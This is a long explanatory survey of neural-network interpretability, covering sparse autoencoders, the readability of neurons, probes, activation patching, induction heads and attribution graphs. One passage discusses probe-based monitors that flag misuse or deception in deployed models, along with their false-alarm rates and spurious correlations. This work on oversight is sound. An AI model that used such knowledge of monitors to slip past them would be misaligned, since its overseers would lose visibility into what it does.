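Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer with 512 feedforward neurons. Their main autoencoder had 4,096 features, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and the encoded strings found in web addresses. A person scored features and neurons on a 14-point scale for how clear and consistent their meaning was. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

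Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up in 2024 to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When they fixed this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Radford and colleagues had run the same kind of test on their sentiment unit, which was a single unit rather than a learned direction. The features left out much of what the model knew. For example, it could list all the boroughs of London, but only about 60 per cent of them had a feature in the largest autoencoder. Roughly 65 per cent of that autoencoder's features were never active.

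### Problems with the learned features

Several of the method's failures follow from its loss function. If an activation contains one feature at strength 1, the autoencoder minimizes (1 − f)² + λf by setting the feature's strength to f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1 that is 0.95, so even a perfect dictionary underestimates how strong its features are.

The penalty can also favor a misleading dictionary. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with s" and another, at right angles, for the word "short". When "short" appears, both are present, with a total strength of 2. A single dictionary vector halfway between them can represent the same combination with a strength of only 1.41. The autoencoder can therefore lower the penalty by using this vector for "short" and leaving the "starts with s" feature off. Someone who inspects the "starts with s" feature will then find a sensible pattern with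 unexplained gaps. Barez and colleagues list this problem, known as feature absorption, along with duplicate features and the splitting of one feature into several.

Dictionaries also vary from one training run to another. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders from different random starting weights on the same Llama 3 8B activations, and only about 30 per cent of the features matched. A dictionary that depends mostly on its starting point is hard to regard as the model's own list of concepts. Researchers have also trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and common summary scores often failed to distinguish the resulting features from those of trained models. The input text may contain many sparse features that even a random network preserves. Untrained networks posed the same difficulty for Elman's clusters.

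Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* reports that autoencoders can reconstruct activations closely and still leave polysemantic features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* summarizes the disappointments of 2024 and 2025. A feature that seemed to mean "God", for example, might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods in practical uses such as lie detection. Curved features are also difficult, because an autoencoder needs several separate vectors to cover a circle, such as the one formed by the days of the week. Researchers still use autoencoders, and Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, lists them for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

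### The return to neurons

Researchers thought they needed autoencoders because individual neurons seemed unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence about neurons. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence, including the neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

Cammarata now describes that neuron as a detector of V shapes, which pointed cat faces and the fronts of cars share. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases matter because almost any two things have something in common, so a description invented afterwards is convincing only if it predicts what else the neuron will respond to.

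Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car. According to Cammarata, neurons in language models respond to odd combinations of inputs because they start responding to related inputs during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself".

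The figures that attracted the most attention come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in such models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. About 90 per cent of poles had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata cautions that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single function.

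In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. Since the model has not changed, the increase must come entirely from better tools and different criteria, but nobody has separated their effects. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly warns in *I Can See Everything* that the figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely.

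Even in InceptionV1, studying individual neurons may miss some features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the model's early layers. It found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set researchers had identified among the neurons, and it split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more exacting tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that activates only some of its feedforward networks for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent, so the model relies mostly on the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a separate model used it to predict when the neuron would fire. The predictions were right 95 per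 cent of the time, although the comparison was with random text, which is usually easy to rule out. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

A feedforward neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, used the Jacobian lens to read these vectors. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron contributes the word "John".

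In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1 per cent of the time. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. The lens translates contributions into words, so it is less reliable for neurons whose effects have no obvious name. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that steering a model with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

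Arora and colleagues had already reported in January that feedforward neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as autoencoder features do. In one of their tests, on subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. Lakretz and colleagues had used the same task to study an LSTM, in which two units stood out. An LSTM can't go back to the subject when it reaches the verb, as a transformer can, so it has more use for units dedicated to storing the subject's number.

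The new results make it less likely that Karpathy's figure of 5 per cent describes LSTMs themselves. It came from comparing each cell's value with the text, without studying the cell's effect on the output, and the John neuron shows how much that method can miss. But there are two reasons not to assume that most LSTM cells are readable as well. First, Cammarata found broader neurons in smaller image models, and an LSTM with 512 cells per layer is tiny by current standards. Second, an LSTM cell also has to store information from step to step, so it resembles a coordinate of the residual stream at least as much as a feedforward neuron, and the studies of 2026 do not claim that those coordinates are readable. Researchers could settle the matter by applying the test that Tigges and colleagues devised to LSTM cells. They would describe the quote cell in words, replace its values with ones predicted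 from the description, and check whether the network still closes its quotations.

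## Probes

Karpathy and colleagues started from a cell and searched for a property of the text that matched its values. Probing reverses the order. The researcher first picks a property, such as a word's part of speech, and then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict it from the network's activations. The probe can draw on all the units at once, so the property doesn't need a unit of its own. The procedure has five steps:

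1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Run text through the network and save the activations at one layer, one vector h per word.
3. Label each vector with the property.
4. Train the probe to predict the label from h.
5. Measure its accuracy on text that it did not see during training.

A linear probe computes

probabilities of the labels = softmax(A h + b)

The matrix A has one row per label. A label's score is the dot product of its row with h, plus an offset from b. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Training adjusts only A and b.

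In the two-unit network described earlier, the first item of the sequence left only a small trace, a value of 0.76 or 0.87 in unit 1, and the first principal component missed it. A probe finds it easily. With two labels the formula reduces to

probability that the first item was 1 = g(100 × unit 1 − 81.5)

with the same function g as in the parity unit. This gives the right answer for all four sequences with more than 99 per cent confidence. But the probe gets there by multiplying a tiny difference by 100, and nothing shows that the network itself makes any use of that difference. Most disputes about probes concern this gap between what activations contain and what the network uses.

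### From translation models to nested arithmetic

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trace probing to linear classifiers trained on word vectors around 2015. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight applied such classifiers to the hidden states of recurrent translation networks and recovered syntactic information about the source sentence, although the networks had learned only from pairs of sentences. Ettinger and colleagues in language research and Alain and Bengio in computer vision independently introduced similar probes that same year.

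*Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany et al., 2016) studied LSTMs that compress a sentence into one vector and then reconstruct the sentence from it. Probes used that vector to predict which of eight length ranges the sentence fell into, with 82 to 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for always guessing the most common range. A probe given the sentence vector and the vectors of two of the sentence's words could tell which word came first with up to 91 per cent accuracy.

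For comparison, Adi and colleagues probed a plain average of the sentence's word vectors. An average contains no information about word order, yet the probe scored 70 per cent on the order task. Some words tend to come before others in English, and a probe that receives both words can learn these tendencies, so 70 per cent is a fairer baseline than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The probe also scored 45 to 65 per cent on sentence length. It can infer the number of words from the size of the average, because unrelated vectors partly cancel and the average of n of them shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The average of 8 word vectors is about 0.35 times as long as a single vector, and the average of 32 is about 0.18 times as long.

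In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes to decide between two algorithms. They trained recurrent networks to read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and output the result. Their best network had 15 hidden units and was a GRU, a gated design simpler than the LSTM.

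One way to solve the task is recursive. It works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results of the outer brackets until they are needed. The other is cumulative. It keeps one running total for the whole expression and remembers whether the current bracket calls for adding or subtracting. The two procedures agree on the answer but hold different values along the way:

| Number just read | Recursive: value inside the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
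|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear probe, which they called a diagnostic classifier, for each column. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. On expressions of the same length, another probe predicted with 93 per cent accuracy whether the network should currently be adding or subtracting.

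Comparing two targets is a stronger design than testing for a single property. A probe may find quantities in a hidden state that the network never uses, so a high score for the running total alone would have proved little. Here both targets came from complete procedures for solving the task, and the same kind of probe read them from the same states. Because the procedures required different values at the same moment, evidence for one counted against the other. One target may still be easier to read from any recurrent network, trained or not, and probing an untrained GRU for both would show by how much.

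The probes also exposed a flaw in the cumulative account, which had fit best. The cumulative probes did badly on expressions such as (8 − (5 − (7 − 2))), which should be easy for the cumulative procedure because all the brackets close at the end and it never has to return to an earlier sign. They did very well on expressions such as (((8 − 5) − 7) − 2), which do require returning to an earlier sign. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU only roughly approximates the cumulative procedure. The values they read from the GRU also changed gradually at every symbol, while the procedure's total changes abruptly at each number and stays constant until the next.

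### Untrained networks and random labels

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed LSTMs trained on several tasks and LSTMs with random initial weights. A probe on the first layer of an untrained LSTM identified parts of speech with 93.8 per cent accuracy, against 97.0 per cent for the best of the trained networks. On a finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags, the gap was about 8 percentage points.

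As Plate warned, Elman's trees had the same problem, because even random weights preserve traces of the words a network has read. Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probes were using these traces to recognize combinations of neighboring words and memorize the tags that went with them. Memorizing takes many examples, so they cut the probes' training data to 1 per cent. Accuracy on the untrained network fell to 74.5 per cent, below the 81.8 per cent from giving each word its most frequent tag. On the best trained network it was still 94.8 per cent. They also trained probes to name neighboring words, and these did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any of the trained ones. Training had therefore made grammar easier to read while discarding some detail about individual words.

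Hewitt and Liang measured memorization directly. Their control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it keeps in every sentence. Knowing grammar is no help with this task, and a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are their results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs:

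| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe improved accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a point, although it could memorize almost anything. Measuring selectivity also changed how the layers compared. ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6 per cent) than its first and barely more accurate than an untrained LSTM layer (96.3 per cent). But its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, so probes on the second layer probably depended less on recognizing words.

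Selectivity has critics too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts a model for the tags. The method looked the least selective because it reached 74.5 per cent accuracy on the control task, which uses random tags, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. A probe's accuracy on the control task can vary with the representation it reads, because the representation supplies the information about which word is present. The task therefore doesn't measure only the probe's own ability.

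Researchers responded to these objections by using simpler probes, training them on fewer labels and reporting baselines. These changes don't show that a network uses the information a probe finds. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and observe the network's behavior, as Giulianelli and colleagues did in 2018 when they used a probe to alter an LSTM's hidden states. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) argues that the same criticisms apply to newer work on transformers, including sparse autoencoders, which it treats as unsupervised probes.

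### Syntax trees as distances

Probes moved to transformers with little modification. In a footnote to *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) state that they developed their hypotheses on LSTM models such as ELMo and applied them unchanged to BERT, a transformer.

They wanted to know whether a model represents a sentence's whole syntax tree, in which lines link each word to the words that depend on it. In Elman's sentence "boys who Mary chases feed cats", "boys" is one link from "feed", though three words separate them. "Mary" is closer to "feed" in the sentence but three links away in the tree, by way of "chases" and "boys". The structural probe learns a matrix B such that

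‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

Squared distance suits trees because it can equal the number of links between two words. Suppose each link has a length of 1 and its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The path from "Mary" to "feed" has three links, so by Pythagoras the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by connecting each sentence's words into the tree with the shortest total predicted distance and measuring the percentage of correct links. The larger version of BERT scored 82.5 per cent and ELMo 77.0 per cent, compared with 59.8 per cent for an untrained LSTM layer and 48.9 per cent for linking each word to the next. The matrix B needed only 64 to 128 output dimensions, although the activations had 1,024 entries in ELMo and the larger BERT. Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a deep network would have parsed more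 accurately, but they preferred a restrictive probe because its success supports a specific claim about geometry. That success does not show that the models use this geometry to predict words.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) combined probing with a causal test. They trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello. In this game, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move turns over the opposing discs it traps in a line. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "E3, D3", not the board or the rules, but the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time.

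For every square, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the residual stream whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 per cent at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained copy of the model. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. Their error on the untrained copy stayed above 25 per cent, so the probes alone could not account for the low error on the trained model.

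"Emergent World Representations" tested whether Othello-GPT used the board state that probes could decode from its activations. The researchers picked one square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

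*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the board representation is linear when each disc is labeled "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with these labels, up from 75.0 per cent with color labels. Li and colleagues had used color labels and concluded that the representation was nonlinear.

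A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let s be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when m × s = 1. No threshold on a weighted sum of m and s classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly, so a linear probe fails even if the activations encode both numbers exactly. A hidden layer can compute the product, so the nonlinear probe was doing part of the computation itself, which comparison with the untrained baseline could not show.

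Adi and colleagues assumed that if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, the vector does not usefully encode it. Othello-GPT shows the risk of drawing that conclusion from one kind of probe and one set of labels, because the model encoded almost everything needed to work out the colors, but in terms the first researchers had not tried.

The new probe also made the causal test simpler. To turn a disc over, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. To remove a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which left 0.02. But the model can also predict legal moves without the complete board. From about the middle of the game, it often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggested that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty,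 although changing the represented board still changed the predictions late in the game.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board. Researchers now also use the board probes to check other results, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) does with its descriptions of individual neurons.

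### Probes on large models

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which can write out their reasoning before answering. Patching a hidden state from this reasoning into another run sometimes recovers the correct answer. The study uses probes trained to predict which states will do this.

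States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the study trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. It scored all the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful state gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. The real probes beat their controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, so they had learned something besides position.

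A probe can also monitor a deployed model for signs of misuse or deception. Barez and colleagues include monitoring among the main safety applications of mechanistic interpretability. Probes suit monitoring because the model computes the activations anyway, and a linear probe adds only one dot product per label.

A monitor that is highly accurate in a test may not be useful, because the behavior it is meant to detect may be rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 95 of them but flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That produces about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations is harmful. A reasonable use for such a monitor would be to choose conversations for a slower and more expensive check.

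A probe used as a monitor needs only a correlation that persists after deployment, even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. The causal objection is therefore less pressing, and the choice of training examples matters more. If most of the harmful examples concern chemistry, the probe may learn to detect chemistry rather than harm. Testing it on harmless chemistry questions would expose this mistake, but a held-out test drawn from the same collection would not.

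## From interventions to circuits

A probe that serves as a monitor can make do with a correlation, but an account of how a network computes its output can't. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, show why with a tiny network that adds three digits, i, j and k. Its hidden units are

unit 1 = i + j

unit 2 = i + j + k

unit 3 = k

and its output is a copy of unit 2. A probe can read i + j from unit 1 without error, which would suggest that the network adds the first two digits and then the third. But unit 1 has no effect on the output.

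Suppose a second network has the same hidden units but outputs the sum of units 1 and 3, so it does add the digits in two stages. Both networks have the same activations and outputs for every input, so no probe or behavioral test can distinguish them. Setting unit 1 to zero reveals the difference, because only the second network's output changes.

### Correcting an LSTM in mid-sentence

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had already run such a test on a recurrent language model, the same LSTM whose units Lakretz and colleagues later ablated. Their test set had 41 natural sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, and nine grammatical but nonsensical variants of each. The LSTM gave the correct verb form the higher probability in 78.1 per cent of the natural sentences and 70.7 per cent of the nonsensical ones.

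To find out where the LSTM went wrong, they trained probes to predict from its activations whether the main verb should be singular or plural. They trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at all the others, a design borrowed from neuroscience. The sentences had five words between subject and verb, including a misleading noun three words after the subject. Probes trained at the subject did poorly at later words, while probes trained at the words in between worked at one another's positions. The LSTM therefore seems to encode number in one form at the subject and in another at the words between subject and verb.

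In sentences where the LSTM chose the wrong verb, the probes were less accurate at the subject and the next word, before the misleading noun appeared. After that noun, their accuracy fell below chance, which suggests that the state now encoded the wrong grammatical number. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded instead that the information was gone by then.

They then intervened at the subject, where the trouble seemed to start. They stopped the LSTM there, applied the probes to the hidden state and memory cells of both layers, and moved these activations a short way along the gradient that reduced the probes' error. For a logistic probe with weights w, the correction is

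new h = h + 0.5 × (y − p) × w

where p is the probability the probe gives to a plural verb, and y is 1 if the correct verb is plural and 0 if it is singular. If the verb should be plural and p is 0.3, the state moves by 0.35 w. If p is already 0.95, it moves by only 0.025 w. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on the natural sentences (three more correct out of 41) and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on the nonsensical ones (18 more out of 369). In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the LSTM had scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". The correction lowered the score of "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44 and left those of the other words nearly unchanged. Probes at later words also became more accurate, even on the gates, which the researchers had not changed.

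The result shows that the LSTM's later computation depends on the directions the probes found. It doesn't show that the LSTM could do better on its own, because the researchers supplied the right answer with every correction. The LSTM still got six natural sentences wrong. The correction may have been too small, later words may have overwritten it, or the choice of verb may also depend on information the probes missed.

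### Activation patching

A push along a probe's gradient can take a hidden state to a place the network never reaches by itself. Activation patching reduces this problem by using values that the network computed on another input:

1. Run the network on a clean input and save its activations.
2. Run it on an altered input that changes the answer, and record the output.
3. Run it on the altered input again, but replace one activation with the value saved from the clean run. Let the network compute everything after that point as usual.
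4. Measure how far the output moves from the altered answer towards the clean one.
5. Repeat for other activations.

For the two adding networks, let the clean input be 4, 5, 6 and the altered input 1, 2, 3. Unit 1 is 9 in the clean run and 3 in the altered run.

| Network | Clean output | Altered output | Altered output with unit 1 patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies unit 2 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Adds units 1 and 3 | 15 | 6 | 12 |

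The patch changes the second network's output to 9 + 3 = 12, which closes two-thirds of the gap between 6 and 15, but it closes none of the gap in the first network.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the altered run into the clean one, and the results may differ. Suppose two units both carry the answer and the network needs only one of them. Restoring either unit in the altered run repairs the output, but damaging either one in the clean run has no effect on it. If the network needs both units, restoring one has no effect, but damaging one breaks the output. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss a component that matters.

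### Early uses in transformers

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applies a method from medical statistics that separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable, or mediator. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches for which patients take aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the disease too. The paper treats neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 as mediators, like the aspirin in this example.

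After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure how much of this change passed through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" and set the neuron to its value for "man":

indirect effect = (ratio with the neuron patched ÷ original ratio) − 1

Researchers tested attention heads on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the smallest standard GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. Many of the other 134 heads also influenced the result, but patching them reduced the effect and partly canceled the contribution of the rest.

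In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used the same operation, which they called an interchange intervention, to test whether a BERT model used a specific algorithm. The model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication. The algorithm works out how the two nouns are related, then reverses the relation if "not" is present.

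Probes could detect the relation between the nouns at 34 of the 36 places examined in BERT. The researchers then chose one promising place and swapped its vectors between every pair of their 2,678 examples, about seven million swaps. BERT's answers changed as the algorithm predicted for every pair within a group of 98 examples and within three smaller groups. Chance would almost never produce a group larger than 20. This is good evidence that BERT partly follows the algorithm, though 98 examples are less than 4 per cent of the set, and the swaps covered only one place in the model.

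In a 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues turned this test into a general method based on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some place in the network, and changing the variable has the same effect on the answer as making the matching swap in the network. This must hold for every pair of inputs, so an algorithm that matches on 90 per cent of pairs is only an approximation. They compared BERT with an LSTM on a harder entailment task and found the algorithm's structure on much larger sets of examples in BERT than in the LSTM. But BERT got 88.5 per cent of the test right and the LSTM only 46.3 per cent. Because the LSTM had hardly learned the task, it was unlikely to contain the algorithm that solves it, so the comparison is weak evidence about recurrent networks in general.

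A variable may also lie along a direction that combines many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) includes "distributed" interchange interventions for such cases. If v is a direction of length 1, the swap is

new h = h + (v · h_other − v · h) v

This replaces the part of the activation along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone.

Neel Nanda's popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credits activation patching to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method for editing facts called ROME and used patching to decide where to edit. Saphra and Wiegreffe correct this in a footnote, noting that the 2020 papers had applied patching to neural networks first. Meng and colleagues cite Vig and colleagues for the approach. Both 2020 papers discuss the LSTM experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues as earlier work on interventions.

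Meng and colleagues gave the 48-layer GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". For the altered run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle". Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one clean vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, brought back 8.7 of those points.

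### What a circuit adds

Patching one component at a time identifies important components. A circuit also specifies how they connect. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a circuit as a group of components that closely reproduces the full model's performance on a narrow task.

Testing a connection requires a more selective patch, which changes what one component receives from another while holding other routes fixed. Meng and colleagues did something similar when they restored a clean vector at the subject but froze the feedforward networks' outputs at that position at their noisy values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked about as well as before. The early vectors therefore acted mainly through the feedforward networks in the middle layers. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not have this effect.

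### The induction head, step by step

The best-known transformer circuit is the induction circuit, which predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer models with attention heads but no feedforward networks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then looked for it in larger models.

Take the text "red fox saw a red", in which A is "red" and B is "fox".

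1. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it. At position two, it copies "red" into the residual stream, which now contains both "fox" and the information that the previous token was "red".
2. At position five, the current token is "red". A head in the second layer forms a query from it that matches keys containing "previous token: red". Only position two has such a key.
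3. The same head takes "fox" from position two, copies it to position five, and raises the score for "fox" as the next token.

If the match gets a score of 5 and the other four positions get 0, the second head puts 97 per cent of its attention on "fox". One layer isn't enough, because the key at position two would contain only "fox" and its position, not "red".

The connection between the heads is visible in their weights. Leaving out position information and scaling, the score that position five gives to position two is

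(W_Q x_red) · (W_K W_O W_V x_red)

The matrices W_V and W_O belong to the first head, and W_Q and W_K to the second. Multiplying them gives a table of how strongly each current token attends to positions that follow each possible preceding token. In an induction circuit, the entries should be largest where the two tokens are the same. An investigator can check this from the weights before running any text through the model.

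Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. Random tokens are a stronger test than ordinary text, where a model may predict "fox" after "red" because it has memorized that the words often appear in that order. The researchers suggested that heads in larger models also match similar tokens, so that a head can attend from a word to its translation in an earlier sentence and copy what follows. If so, these heads would account for much of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text.

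Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads appeared in a narrow window early in training, at about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At the same time, the gap between the loss at the 50th token and at the 500th, their measure of in-context learning, grew abruptly. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of this growth shifted too. For small attention-only models, ablations support the claim that these heads cause most in-context learning. For large models, they acknowledge that the evidence is mainly correlational.

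An induction head is also only part of the computation from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a full account of how a model continues "ABABA" would have to explain how the model recognizes the repeating pattern and how it gets from the attended token to the final prediction.

### Choosing between Mary and John

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a longer circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". It does this roughly as follows:

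1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before. Some do so by attending to the first "John" directly, and others work together as an induction circuit.
2. A second group of heads copies this information to the last position, where it changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
3. These later heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

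The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, divided into seven groups. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit (the score before softmax) of "Mary" minus that of "John". A difference of 3 means that "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John".

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The faithfulness test replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. The remaining circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. Completeness requires that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model affect both equally. Minimality requires that every head in the circuit make a difference, at least when some of the others are missing.

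The completeness test matters because the model has backup heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated the main name movers, other heads compensated for much of the loss, so the output alone would have suggested that the name movers hardly mattered. The circuit only partly passed this test. Ablating random sets of heads gave similar results in the circuit and the full model, but a search for the worst cases found sets that gave different results.

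### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

The name-mover circuit consists of attention heads, whose roles researchers could identify one by one. Feedforward networks are harder to include in a circuit because a single computation may involve many neurons. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that first replaces these networks with components that are easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

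A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder uses a few features from a large dictionary to predict a feedforward network's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the model's feedforward networks with the trained transcoder produces the replacement model.

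For a particular prompt, the researchers make three further adjustments. They fix the attention weights at the values the original model computed, fix the scaling factors that the model uses to keep activations in range, and add error terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The result reproduces the original activations exactly on that prompt. It also makes the input to each feature a plain sum:

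input to feature t = sum over sources s of (activation of s × weight from s to t) + constant

Each term in the sum is an edge of the attribution graph. If a feature receives 1.2 from one feature, 0.6 from another and 0.2 from an error term, 60 per cent of its input comes from the first. The researchers remove weak edges, group related features, and try to interpret the remaining graph.

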